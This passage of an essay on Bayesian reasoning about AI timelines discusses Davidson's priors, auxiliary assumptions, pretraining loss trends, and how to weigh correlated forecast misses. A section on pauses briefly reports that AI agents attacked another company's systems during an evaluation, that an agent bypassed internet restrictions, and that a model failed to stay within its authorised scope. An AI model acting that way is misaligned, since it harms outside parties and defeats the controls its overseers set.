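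The next table roughly converts each kind of trial into ordinary years, with f = 1/300 and v = 1. The range for compute depends on whether the largest training run of 2036 costs $100 million or $100 billion.

| Kind of trial | Failures by the end of 2020 | Trials from then to 2036 | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 64 | 16 | 4% |
| Research effort | about 160 | about 40 | 8% |
| Compute | about 190 | about 35 to 70 | 7% to 13% |

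Counting more trials adds both past failures, which lower the forecast, and future chances of success, which raise it. The future chances matter more here because f is so small that even 190 failures don't change the estimated difficulty much.

Davidson also considered how much computation a human brain does in 30 years of learning, and how much animal brains did over evolution. Including these raised his central estimate for compute to 15%. He gave the three kinds of trial equal initial weight, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8% overall, with a range of 1% to 18%.

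How much a disappointing year should count also depends on how trials are measured. If they are measured by compute, a year in which the largest training run grows tenfold counts as about 11 ordinary years, and failure in that year is correspondingly stronger evidence. A year without a larger training run does not count. If the AI Futures Project was right that no training run in 2025 was substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, most of that year barely counts as a trial.

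Davidson calculated in advance that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his 8% probability of AGI by 2036 would fall to 4.6%. Most of that drop comes from losing five of the 16 years in the forecast, which alone would lower the probability to about 5.5%. The rest comes from concluding that AGI is harder than he had assumed.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to treating each year of AI research like a coin toss is that researchers build on earlier work, so success was far less likely in 1957 than in 1990. Davidson replies with a model in which AGI requires several separate achievements. This model gives very low chances of success in the early years, but within about 50 years its yearly probabilities are within a factor of two of the simple model's, provided that both models give the same chance of success in the first 100 years.

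That reply works only for someone who has no idea how many achievements remain, and most forecasters do have opinions about what AI still lacks. Davidson's own figures show how much the number matters. When he applies Laplace's rule to each achievement separately, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% if one is outstanding, 4% if two are and 0.8% if three are. He assumes here that the difficulty of one achievement is no evidence of the difficulty of the next, which he calls an aggressive assumption.

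A related complaint is that the method ignores the best evidence, which is what AI can already do and how fast it is improving. Davidson left this evidence out on purpose, because he wanted a starting point that people could update with it afterwards. He accepts that the method is less useful when someone can measure the fraction of the work already done. Scaling-based forecasters claim they can come close to measuring it. If their trends are reliable, the trends should dominate the forecast; otherwise, the forecasters have to fall back on a prior of this kind.

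On the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a commenter calls the approach useless because nobody can say what the "first trial" was, let alone give it a sensible probability. Whether the first trial lasts a month or a year makes no difference, because Davidson chooses f by asking how likely success is within 50 or 100 years. The objection about probability is harder to answer, because the calendar-year forecast for 2036 runs from 0.5% at f = 1/3000 to 12% at f = 1/50, the lowest and highest values he thought anyone could defend.

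Davidson also considers whether the same reasoning would make absurd events look likely, such as turning lead into gold by alchemy. He answers that the inputs would be different. People tried alchemy for centuries, few work on it now, and a forecaster would think it much more likely to be impossible. He is less sure that his inputs can tell similar goals apart, since the judgements behind them are vague. Someone using the method for superintelligence might well choose nearly the same f as for AGI, although superintelligence is harder.

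### Setting a prior without fitting it to the result

A prior should contain only what the forecaster knew before the result, which is hard to ensure once she knows the result. Suppose the moderate forecaster decides because of the miss that her 30% on fast progress was naive, and lowers it to 20% before applying Bayes' rule. She has then counted the miss twice, and she ends at 9% instead of 14%. The opposite error is to remember being more cautious than she was, so that the miss seems to require no change. The best protection against both errors is to use a prior that somebody wrote down at the time, such as Eli Lifland's range of dates from April 2025.

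When no such record exists, Davidson recommends reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble the one in question. He considered four:

- Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years. Because he had picked successes, he adjusted for that and got 1/300 as a cautious estimate of f and 1/50 as an optimistic one.
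- Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. If f were above 1/100 for each of them, implausibly many would arrive in a decade.
- Technologies that transformed work and society in the past. They are so rare that f should be below 1/130.
- Well-known mathematical conjectures. Mathematicians settle an open one with a chance of about 1/170 per year.

He thinks all four arguments are weak and that a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more. Still, none of the arguments uses the fact that AGI hasn't arrived, so a forecaster can update on that fact afterwards without counting it twice.

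However, Davidson adjusted some inputs by asking whether the resulting probabilities looked reasonable, so his inputs aren't fully independent of the result. For example, if someone in 1956 gave AGI a 20% chance of being impossible, the failures up to 2020 would have raised this to 23% if f was 1/300, but to 67% if f was 1/10. Davidson finds the larger jump implausible and treats it as a reason to reject high values of f. This check is sensible, but someone who already has an answer in mind could use it to get there. He also suggested applying the method to technologies that people in 1920 thought would be important and seeing how well its forecasts would have done, a test that would be harder to manipulate.

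Someone who can't choose between priors can use several and let the evidence change their weights. Davidson, for example, starts with equal weight on first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. The 64 years of failure reduce the weight on 1/10 to 7% and raise the weight on 1/1000 to 56%, which gives AGI a 5.4% chance by 2036. Keeping the weights equal would give 9.5%, and Davidson shows that fixed weights also lead to contradictory probabilities for the same event. The starting weights should not already reflect the failures. A forecaster who gave 1/10 a low starting weight because AGI didn't arrive in the 1960s would again count the same evidence twice.

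### When evidence outweighs the prior

In Davidson's formula, the prior contributes 1/f to the denominator and the failures contribute n/v, so the failures outweigh the prior once n is larger than v/f. With one virtual success, that takes ten years for someone who started at 1/10 and 300 years for someone who started at 1/300. Estimates that start at 1/10 and 1/1000 differ by a factor of 100 at first, by a factor of 14 after 64 years of failure, and by a factor of two after 1,000 years.

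For milestones, the number of misses needed to offset a difference in priors depends on the Bayes factor and the gap in prior odds. The enthusiast's odds on fast against steady progress are 48 times the sceptic's, and each miss multiplies both by 0.43. The enthusiast would therefore need between four and five independent misses to reach the sceptic's starting odds. After five, the enthusiast would give fast progress a probability of 3% and the sceptic would give it almost none, which would settle their disagreement.

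They would still disagree about whether AI was stalling, with the enthusiast putting the probability at 59% and the sceptic at 84%. More misses would settle this slowly, because a miss is only 1.36 times as likely under a stall as under steady progress. A milestone that AI reaches late is much more informative. If a late arrival had a 90% chance of happening under steady progress and a 10% chance under a stall, it would be about as strong evidence for steady progress as seven misses are for a stall.

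In real forecasts, priors often differ by more than any single result can make up. The 50% assumed for Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI corresponds to odds about 16 times those of Greenblatt's 6%. Reaching the ambitious milestone he had set for June 2026 would have multiplied his odds by only 2.8. Two independent results of that strength would have raised his probability to 33%, still well below the 50% assumed for Anthropic.

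## Deciding which assumption a miss counts against

The calculations so far treat a miss as evidence about the scaling view alone. But someone who predicts a score of 85% by summer assumes that methods improve with scale, that a company will train the larger model on time, that the test measures the skill fairly, and that somebody will publish the score. A miss suggests that at least one of these assumptions was wrong, but doesn't show which.

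In 1906, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that physicists never test a hypothesis by itself, because they need other assumptions to derive any prediction from it. A failed experiment shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the other assumptions is false. Duhem thought logic could not determine which, and left the choice to the physicist's good sense. Philosophers call this Duhem's problem, and they call the other assumptions auxiliary assumptions.

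### Dividing the blame

Jon Dorling showed in 1979 that Bayes' rule can help decide which assumption to blame for a failed prediction, a choice Duhem left to good sense. His example was John Couch Adams's 1853 finding that Newton's theory explained only about half of a slow acceleration in the Moon's motion, assuming tidal friction was too weak to matter. Dorling gave Newton's theory a prior of 90% and the tidal assumption a prior of 60%. After the failed prediction, the theory was still at almost 90%, but the tidal assumption had fallen to 0.3%. The tidal assumption lost so much more mainly because strong tidal friction could explain the size of the discrepancy, while no rival theory of gravity could.

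The same method works for AI. Suppose there is a 70% chance that scaling continues to work and, independently, a 60% chance that a planned scale-up (a much larger training run) took place. The chance of reaching the milestone is 90% if both are true and 20% otherwise.

| Scaling works | Scale-up took place | Prior | Chance of a miss | Posterior after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 42% | 10% | 8.3% |
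| Yes | No | 28% | 80% | 44.3% |
| No | Yes | 18% | 80% | 28.5% |
| No | No | 12% | 80% | 19.0% |

Adding the first two rows gives scaling a probability of about 53% after the miss. The probability of the scale-up falls further, to about 37%. If the company then confirms that it carried out the larger run, the probability of scaling drops to 23%. If it turns out that the run never happened, the probability of scaling returns to 70%, its value before the miss.

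How far a miss lowers confidence in scaling depends heavily on how sure the forecaster was of the auxiliary assumption. Someone who had been 95% sure that the scale-up would happen, instead of 60%, would lower their confidence in scaling to 28% after the miss. A forecaster who never doubted the company's plans can't later put much of the blame for the miss on those plans without evidence.

Michael Strevens derived a general rule for this in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001). Let h be the main hypothesis and a the auxiliary assumption. If the evidence does nothing except rule out the two being true together, then

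$$P(h \mid \text{not both}) = P(h)\,\frac{1-P(a \mid h)}{1-P(a \mid h)\,P(h)}$$

For the example, this gives 48%. The true answer is a little higher because the miss doesn't completely rule out both assumptions being true. A miss had a 10% chance of happening even if both were true.

Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that evidence usually bears on the hypothesis in other ways too, and that the condition for ignoring those is much stronger than it looks. Strevens replied that his rule is a good approximation when the other effects are negligible.

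The objection matters in practice. In the table, the probability that scaling works returns to exactly 70% because the milestone was equally unlikely in the last three rows. But AI might reach a milestone by some other route, which is more likely if scaling works. If the milestone had only a 5% chance when scaling doesn't work, learning that the company skipped the larger run would bring the probability back only to 66%, so the miss would still count slightly against scaling.

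Independence is even more doubtful, because companies decide whether to scale up based partly on how well scaling is working. Suppose they skip a planned run 30% of the time if scaling works and 63% of the time if it doesn't. The overall chance of a scale-up is still about 60%, but learning that it didn't happen now lowers the probability that scaling works to 53%. How much a skipped run counts against scaling therefore depends on why the company skipped it.

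### Which link to check first

A forecast that AI will reach a milestone in ordinary use depends on at least five assumptions: companies will use as much computing power as the forecaster expected, the model's prediction error will fall as expected, the test will measure the ability properly, the ability will carry over to real work, and people will deploy the model.

If each link independently had a 90% chance of holding, all five would hold only 59% of the time. After a miss caused by a broken link, the chance that any particular link broke is 24%. For each link not yet checked, that chance rises to 29% once one other link is confirmed and to 53% once three are. If four are confirmed, the last must have failed. It makes sense to check the easiest links first, and computing power is often one of them.

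### GPT-5 and the scale-up that didn't happen

Many people treated GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, as a test of scaling. OpenAI had previously increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 was probably the first GPT to use less compute than the model immediately before it.

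The reason was a change in where extra compute helped most. Companies first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then train it further for useful tasks (post-training). Until late 2024, they typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New techniques for training models to reason then made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $2 million of post-training would need only $20 million of pretraining, instead of $200 million, to match the old performance.

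OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too many experiments and too much time when Anthropic was ahead in coding and customers were waiting. These figures cover only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute was probably rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

GPT-5 was therefore a poor test of what 100 times more compute would do. GPT-4.5 is a better test of a larger pretraining run. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at a model called "GPT-5", so a sceptic could reasonably argue that OpenAI attempted the scale-up, was disappointed by the result and gave the model a more modest name.

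Someone who expected automated research by 2028 because companies would soon train much larger models was predicting the training runs as well as their effects. If the runs don't happen, that date becomes less likely even if scaling works perfectly. Ryan Greenblatt was right to lower his probability for 2029 after GPT-5, since much larger runs were one way he thought an early date could come about.

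### Prediction error, at last in public

For most of this period nobody outside the companies could check whether prediction error was still falling. Fortune (2025) reported that some people in the field thought companies had largely exhausted the gains from pretraining, and were surprised when Google said it had improved pretraining for Gemini 3 Pro.

In November 2026, OpenAI published log-perplexity figures for its own base models (the models before post-training) in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Log-perplexity is another name for loss, the measure of prediction error in the scaling laws. If the logarithm is the usual natural one, a value of 0.91 means that the model gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 40%, and a value of 0.76 means about 47%.

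Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists what OpenAI saw at different levels:

| Log-perplexity | What appeared |
|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | new abilities expected, but OpenAI doesn't know which |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the published data, which cover 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall of 0.1 takes four and a half years at the earlier rate and less than eight months at the later one.

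These figures largely explain why people thought pretraining was finished. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The exception was the larger GPT-4.5, whose loss was similar to that of the much later GPT-5.5. So the one large run reduced prediction error, while OpenAI's other models stayed level as the company put its effort elsewhere. This fits better with the view that pretraining had not been scaled up than with the view that scaling had stopped working. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, also sees the data as evidence that pretraining is still improving.

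The cause of the 2026 acceleration is less clear. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI attributes it mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to AI doing some of the research. If better algorithms reduce loss, that supports a forecast that counts algorithms among its inputs, but it is only a weak test of the narrower claim that more compute is enough. Outsiders could separate the effects of algorithms and compute only if OpenAI published how much compute it used for each model.

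Part of the curve's shape could also come from the measurement. With GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer uses 10% fewer tokens for the same code, each token carries more information, and a model that predicts the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would score 1.01 instead of 0.91. That could hide several years of improvement. It could not easily produce the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, also suspects that the shape is an artifact, partly because OpenAI measured loss on code and newer models train on more code.

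### From prediction error to ability

Even when loss falls as predicted, a particular ability may not appear. Pachocki acknowledged that the abilities in the table weren't obvious in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would come at which loss. So if a model reaches a given loss without the ability a forecaster predicted, the mistake is most likely the assumption that the ability would come at that loss.

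Abilities can also improve while loss stays the same. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* studies 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, all of them open-weight models, which anyone can download and measure. Vladimir Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its base model's loss and its release date. Scores at a given loss rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models. About half of the progress therefore came from something other than lower loss, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. The result was similar when he measured loss on code, web text or other data, which weakens Ord's worry about code but doesn't settle the question for OpenAI's models.

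A correct forecast can also rest on a wrong assumption. A forecaster who expected AI to improve between 2023 and 2025 because pretraining would keep lowering loss would have been right about the improvement but largely wrong about the reason, at least at OpenAI.

### Testing, transfer and deployment

Many tests have faults, but a fault has to be large enough to explain the miss. The broken problems in SWE-bench Verified explained only about an eighth of the shortfall in *AI 2027*'s prediction. Scores from different companies may also not be directly comparable, an objection Microsoft's AI chief raised about perplexity scores, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A milestone such as "the leading company reaches a loss of 0.7" would need a shared dataset before anyone could grade it.

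Strong performance on a sound test may not carry over to real work. Mowshowitz found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, and he kept mostly using a Claude model. That is one user's impression, but Ramez Naam makes a more systematic claim about how test performance relates to real work by comparing benchmarks with OpenAI's internal work.

A failure to transfer doesn't count against the scaling laws, but it can still undermine a forecast of superintelligence. The stall hypothesis includes the possibility that methods keep improving but the improvements stop mattering. If AI kept getting better at tests while research teams got little more out of it, the forecast would fail.

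Missed predictions about deployment are usually the weakest evidence about scaling. Shopping by AI agents grew 80-fold in three months in late 2026, according to Mowshowitz, but from a base so small that it had no effect on the overall economy. A prediction of such an effect for 2026 would have failed, mostly because customers and shops take a long time to change their habits. Deployment misses matter more for forecasts that depend on revenue to pay for the next generation of data centres.

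### Pauses and withheld models

In 2026 companies also delayed AI on purpose. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked another company's systems during an evaluation. In late September it paused training of its most capable models again, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

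These delays are weak evidence about whether scaling works, and they mildly favour it, because companies are more likely to stop training over alarming behaviour if models are becoming powerful. Suppose a safety pause had a 30% chance of happening if scaling works and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Someone who was 70% confident that scaling works should then become 88% confident on hearing of the pause. If the company had instead cancelled the training run because of disappointing results, that person's confidence would have fallen.

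Still, the pauses can explain only short delays so far. Mowshowitz noted in his Thanksgiving post that GPT-6.2 Astra was already out, so it reached users at most about eight weeks after OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1. The withheld release could explain the whole delay for a milestone due in October and reached in December, but not why one due in March 2026 was late. The pauses may have delayed models still in training by more, but outsiders can't see that yet.

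Many forecasters avoid the problem by making their forecasts conditional on no deliberate slowdown, as Lifland and colleagues did when they called a Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027. Such a forecast is different from a prediction of what will happen. The two are related by

$$P(\text{arrival}) = P(\text{no slowdown})\,P(\text{arrival} \mid \text{no slowdown}) + P(\text{slowdown})\,P(\text{arrival} \mid \text{slowdown})$$

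A forecaster might give superintelligence a 60% chance of arriving by a certain date without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one. If they think a slowdown has a 25% chance, their overall probability is 50%. Another forecaster who states only the 50% figure may agree with them completely.

If a slowdown happens, a forecast conditional on no slowdown counts as neither a hit nor a miss. The forecaster needs to say beforehand what would qualify as a slowdown, such as pauses adding up to three months at the leading companies. Otherwise a two-week pause could excuse any miss. Extending the deadline by the length of the pause is often better than voiding the forecast.

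Voiding forecasts when companies slow down also biases the record against people with short timelines. Companies are more likely to slow down when progress is fast, so the forecasts that still get scored come disproportionately from periods of slower progress.

A longer slowdown is now a real possibility. Mint's *Explained* describes Pachocki's proposal that companies agree not to go below certain levels of perplexity until they can monitor their models better. Ivanov's results suggest that, if open-weight models are a good guide to the leading closed ones, such a cap would at most halve the pace, so that gaining ten points on the Epoch index would take about 17 months instead of nine. If a milestone ten points away had still not been reached after three years of such a cap, the miss would need some other explanation.

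### What experts say after they are wrong

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over nearly twenty years and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked some of them in advance how much each possible outcome would change their minds. Those whose predictions failed changed their minds much less than they had said they would.

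The experts explained their failed predictions in a few ways. Some said that they were "just off on timing" and the event was still coming. Others said they had been almost right. For example, those who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to keep power could point to the coup attempt of August 1991, which might have succeeded. Others blamed a shock from outside their theory, said the conditions for their prediction had never been met, or said they had made the right mistake because the opposite error would have been worse.

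Any of these may be true in a particular case; the coup, for example, might have succeeded. Tetlock was suspicious of the pattern because experts who had been right seldom volunteered that they had almost been wrong. If near misses are common, there should be about as many lucky successes as unlucky failures.

When Tetlock's experts defended their predictions about the Soviet Union as "just off on timing", the defence was vague. AI forecasters can make it testable by giving a new date for the missed milestone. Agents reached 65% on OSWorld a few months late, which is good evidence that the forecast was wrong only about timing. Until a milestone arrives, the same defence is only a new forecast.

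### Progressive and degenerating programmes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos asked in 1970 when scientists may protect a theory from failed predictions. He described science as a contest between research programmes. Each has a hard core of claims that its supporters refuse to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. Lakatos thought such changes were respectable. He called a programme progressive if they lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures after they happen.

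Urbain Le Verrier's work includes an example of each outcome. Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted, so in 1846 he proposed an unknown planet and calculated its position. Astronomers found Neptune very near that position. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for decades without finding it, and in 1915 Einstein's general relativity explained the anomaly without a new planet. Vulcan was a reasonable way to defend Newton's theory at first, because astronomers could test the proposal by looking for the planet, but it became much less reasonable as the searches failed.

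The explanation of GPT-5 has so far held up more like the prediction of Neptune. In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that post-training could not keep growing at the same rate for much more than a year, that training compute would probably return to its old trend, and that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It also said that data shortages might interfere. The sharp fall in loss in 2026 is roughly what we would expect if this account were right, but we can't fully confirm it without compute figures for GPT-6.

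The move from pretraining to post-training is harder to classify. A supporter can fairly say that scaling always meant increasing whatever inputs help most if their forecast included algorithms and post-training from the start, as Lifland's does with effective compute. But someone who predicted that larger pretraining runs would be enough, and later counts every kind of improvement as scaling, has made the claim almost impossible to refute.

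Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic of Lakatos, complained that the standard has no time limit. A degenerating programme might always recover, so its supporters never have to abandon it. Bayes' rule partly solves this problem without setting a deadline. Each excuse that fails its own test lowers the programme's probability, and people can move effort and money elsewhere as that probability falls.

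### When an excuse is legitimate

A forecaster who blames an auxiliary assumption should have evidence other than the miss. In the worked example, the miss alone raises the chance that the scale-up didn't happen from 40% to 63%. The 53% confidence in scaling already reflects that increase. Someone who concludes that the scale-up didn't happen, and returns confidence in scaling to 70%, is treating a 63% chance as a certainty. A company's statement about the training run or an independent estimate of its compute could justify the return to 70%.

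Company statements need careful interpretation, however. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, its vice president for training told Fortune that the company had made improvements across the board, including in pretraining. Yet GPT-5.2's loss was close to GPT-4's, according to figures OpenAI published a year later. The statement and the figures could both be true if OpenAI had learned to reach the same loss more cheaply, but outsiders would have been wrong to infer from the statement that loss was falling quickly.

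The excuse should also lead to a new prediction that could fail. If AI missed the milestone only because the company hadn't completed a scale-up, it should have a 90% chance of reaching the same milestone once the company does. A second miss would lower confidence in scaling from 70% to 23%, and a hit would raise it to 91%.

Mint reports OpenAI's warning that loss has an unknown floor, and that progress will appear to slow as models approach it even though each small gain will mean more. The warning may well be right, since the Chinchilla scaling law includes a loss that would remain even for an ideal model, but it could also become an excuse for a missed forecast. If loss stops falling in 2027, the cause could be either that models are near the floor or that pretraining has stalled. OpenAI could make its explanation testable by estimating the floor now and predicting what models will be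 able to do as they approach it. It would need to do so soon, because at the 2026 rate loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

The forecaster has to treat hits the same way. If AI reaches the milestone in the worked example, confidence in scaling rises from 70% to 88%. But if the scale-up turns out never to have happened, confidence returns to 70%, as it does after a miss. Someone who says that GPT-5 didn't test larger training runs because OpenAI didn't do one can't also count its successes as evidence that larger training runs work.

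## Combining many hits and misses, and judging the forecasters

AI results tend to arrive in batches. A strong new model can raise scores on ten benchmarks in a week, and a delayed one can make ten year-end predictions miss. Someone who applies Bayes' rule to each of those ten misses as if they were independent evidence will end up far too confident.

### What ten misses are worth

Statisticians describe the overlap with an effective number, which is how many independent results would be as informative as the actual ones. If n results have the same spread and every pair has correlation r, the effective number is

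$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

The formula comes from the variance of an average. When n results are independent, their errors partly cancel, and the variance of their average is 1/n of the variance of a single result. Correlated errors cancel less, so the variance of the average is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be if the results were independent.

| Correlation | Ten misses count as | A hundred misses count as |
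|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the correlation between misses is 0.6, ten misses count as about 1.6 independent ones. Another ninety add almost nothing, because the effective number can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation, or about 1.7. Suppose each miss alone would multiply the odds on fast progress by 0.56. Someone who began at 50% would then drop to 0.3% after ten independent misses, but only to about 29% after ten with a correlation of 0.6.

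We should discount related predictions only for the correlation that would remain if we already knew the hypothesis was true. This correlation comes from shared causes such as a late data centre or a starting value that the forecaster got wrong. If ten predictions fail together because scaling has stopped working, we shouldn't discount them for that, because whether scaling still works is what we are trying to find out.

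The formula is only a rule of thumb, and an explicit model of the shared cause can give a very different answer. Suppose ten milestones all depend on one new data centre. There is a 20% chance that it opens late, in which case AI misses all ten. If it opens on time, AI has a 20% chance of missing each milestone under a fast forecast and a 70% chance under a slow one. Treating ten misses as independent would divide the odds on the fast forecast by about 1,800. The odds should actually fall by only about 10%, because a late data centre would cause ten misses under either forecast. Seven misses and three hits would divide the odds by about 340, because the hits show that the data centre opened on time and so a delay can't explain the misses.

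### How lists of predictions mislead

Independent misses may provide no evidence of how often forecasters fail if someone picked them because they were misses. Suppose AI forecasters have made a thousand predictions, and a critic publishes ten that failed. The critic had 100 failures to choose from if 10% of the predictions failed, and 600 if 60% did. Either way, the critic could have filled the list, so it has a Bayes factor of 1 between the two failure rates. If ten predictions chosen at random had all failed, they would favour the 60% rate by about 60 million to one.

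AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) has a milder form of the problem. The site logs what it calls the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By September it had settled five of its 11 predictions and counted four as misses, including Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Predictions often get attention because they are extreme, so this success rate of one in five is a poor guide to how often less famous predictions come true.

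Counting verdicts also ignores how surprising each result was. The site's one hit was AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament had given this a 2.3% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. If a scaling forecaster had given it 50%, the hit would multiply the odds on the scaling view by about 22. If each of the four misses multiplied the odds by 0.56, together they would multiply them by about 0.1. On those assumptions, one hit in five would roughly double the odds on the scaling view.

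Other lists are biased in the opposite direction. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, points to a long record of people saying AI will never do something that it later does. Because "never" has no deadline, such claims can be proven false but not confirmed, so a list of settled ones contains only failures. Similarly, a prediction that AI will do something by 2030 can succeed in 2026 but can't fail until 2030, so scoring such predictions early overstates their success rate.

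A fair sample needs one rule for hits and misses:

1. Choose the source before looking at outcomes, such as every question in a tournament or every dated capability claim in an essay.
2. Choose a cut-off date and include only predictions whose deadlines have passed, even if some of the others have already come true.
3. Report how many predictions were too vague to grade.
4. Score the probability the forecaster gave, where there is one.

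Tournaments come closest to this. Prieto's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) analysed 111 questions that the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned from the forecasting site Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers. The questions' time horizons ranged from six months to more than six years, so the other 42 probably included many of the longest. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* makes the same complaint about a benchmark that compares human and AI forecasters. The benchmark questions answered so far are mostly short-range and rich in data, while those that need more judgement are still open. A sample chosen by a fair rule can therefore still contain almost nothing about the distant future.

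### A year of benchmark forecasts

In the AI Digest survey, 421 people answered a fixed set of forecasting questions about the state of AI at the end of 2025. They were recruited mostly through X and a newsletter. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior, with about three-quarters claiming some experience in AI. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030.

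The last column of the table gives the pace multiplier for each measure. The starting values for three of the benchmarks include o3, a model OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
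| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |

The average pace on the five benchmarks was about 1.15, so AI improved slightly faster than these enthusiasts expected. Revenue grew more than twice as much as they predicted. Part of that error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. The true figure was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have reached only $19 billion.

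Scores on the five benchmarks tend to rise together, and Epoch AI suggests that a single underlying ability may explain this. At a correlation of 0.6, five results would count as about 1.5 independent ones. But the forecast errors look less correlated than the scores. AI fell short of the forecast on one benchmark, nearly matched it on two and easily beat it on the other two. Five results from one year are too few to estimate the correlation well.

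FrontierMath shows how forecasters can react too strongly to a hit. Forecasts made before o3 appeared were much too low. After o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 25%, the median forecast became slightly too high. Part of the jump came from a difference in testing, since OpenAI measured the 25% itself and Epoch AI's tests of o3 gave about 19%.

Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On average, 81% of the ranges for the benchmarks contained the result, which is almost perfect, but only 58% of those for revenue did. Carlini (2025), a computer security researcher, found much more overconfidence when he asked readers of his website for 90% ranges about AI in 2027. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right, whatever happens.

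People who expected human-level machines by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than people who expected them later, but the two groups did about equally well. The later group scored 0.07 higher on average, where individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and a difference that small could easily be chance. So a year of accurate benchmark forecasts did little to show which group was right about the longer term. One reason is that people can agree about benchmarks but disagree about what they mean. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects human-level AI to take decades because he thinks benchmarks are a weak guide to it.

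### Experts, superforecasters and company leaders

Outside this enthusiastic group, forecasters mostly expected progress to be slower than it was. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. At the end of 2025, the median expert predicted that AI would score 14% on the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

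A reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems. Earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems, so only two of GPT-5.2's five were new. A model that could solve 14% of such problems would get five or more right about 5% of the time, so luck is unlikely to explain the result, but it can't be ruled out.

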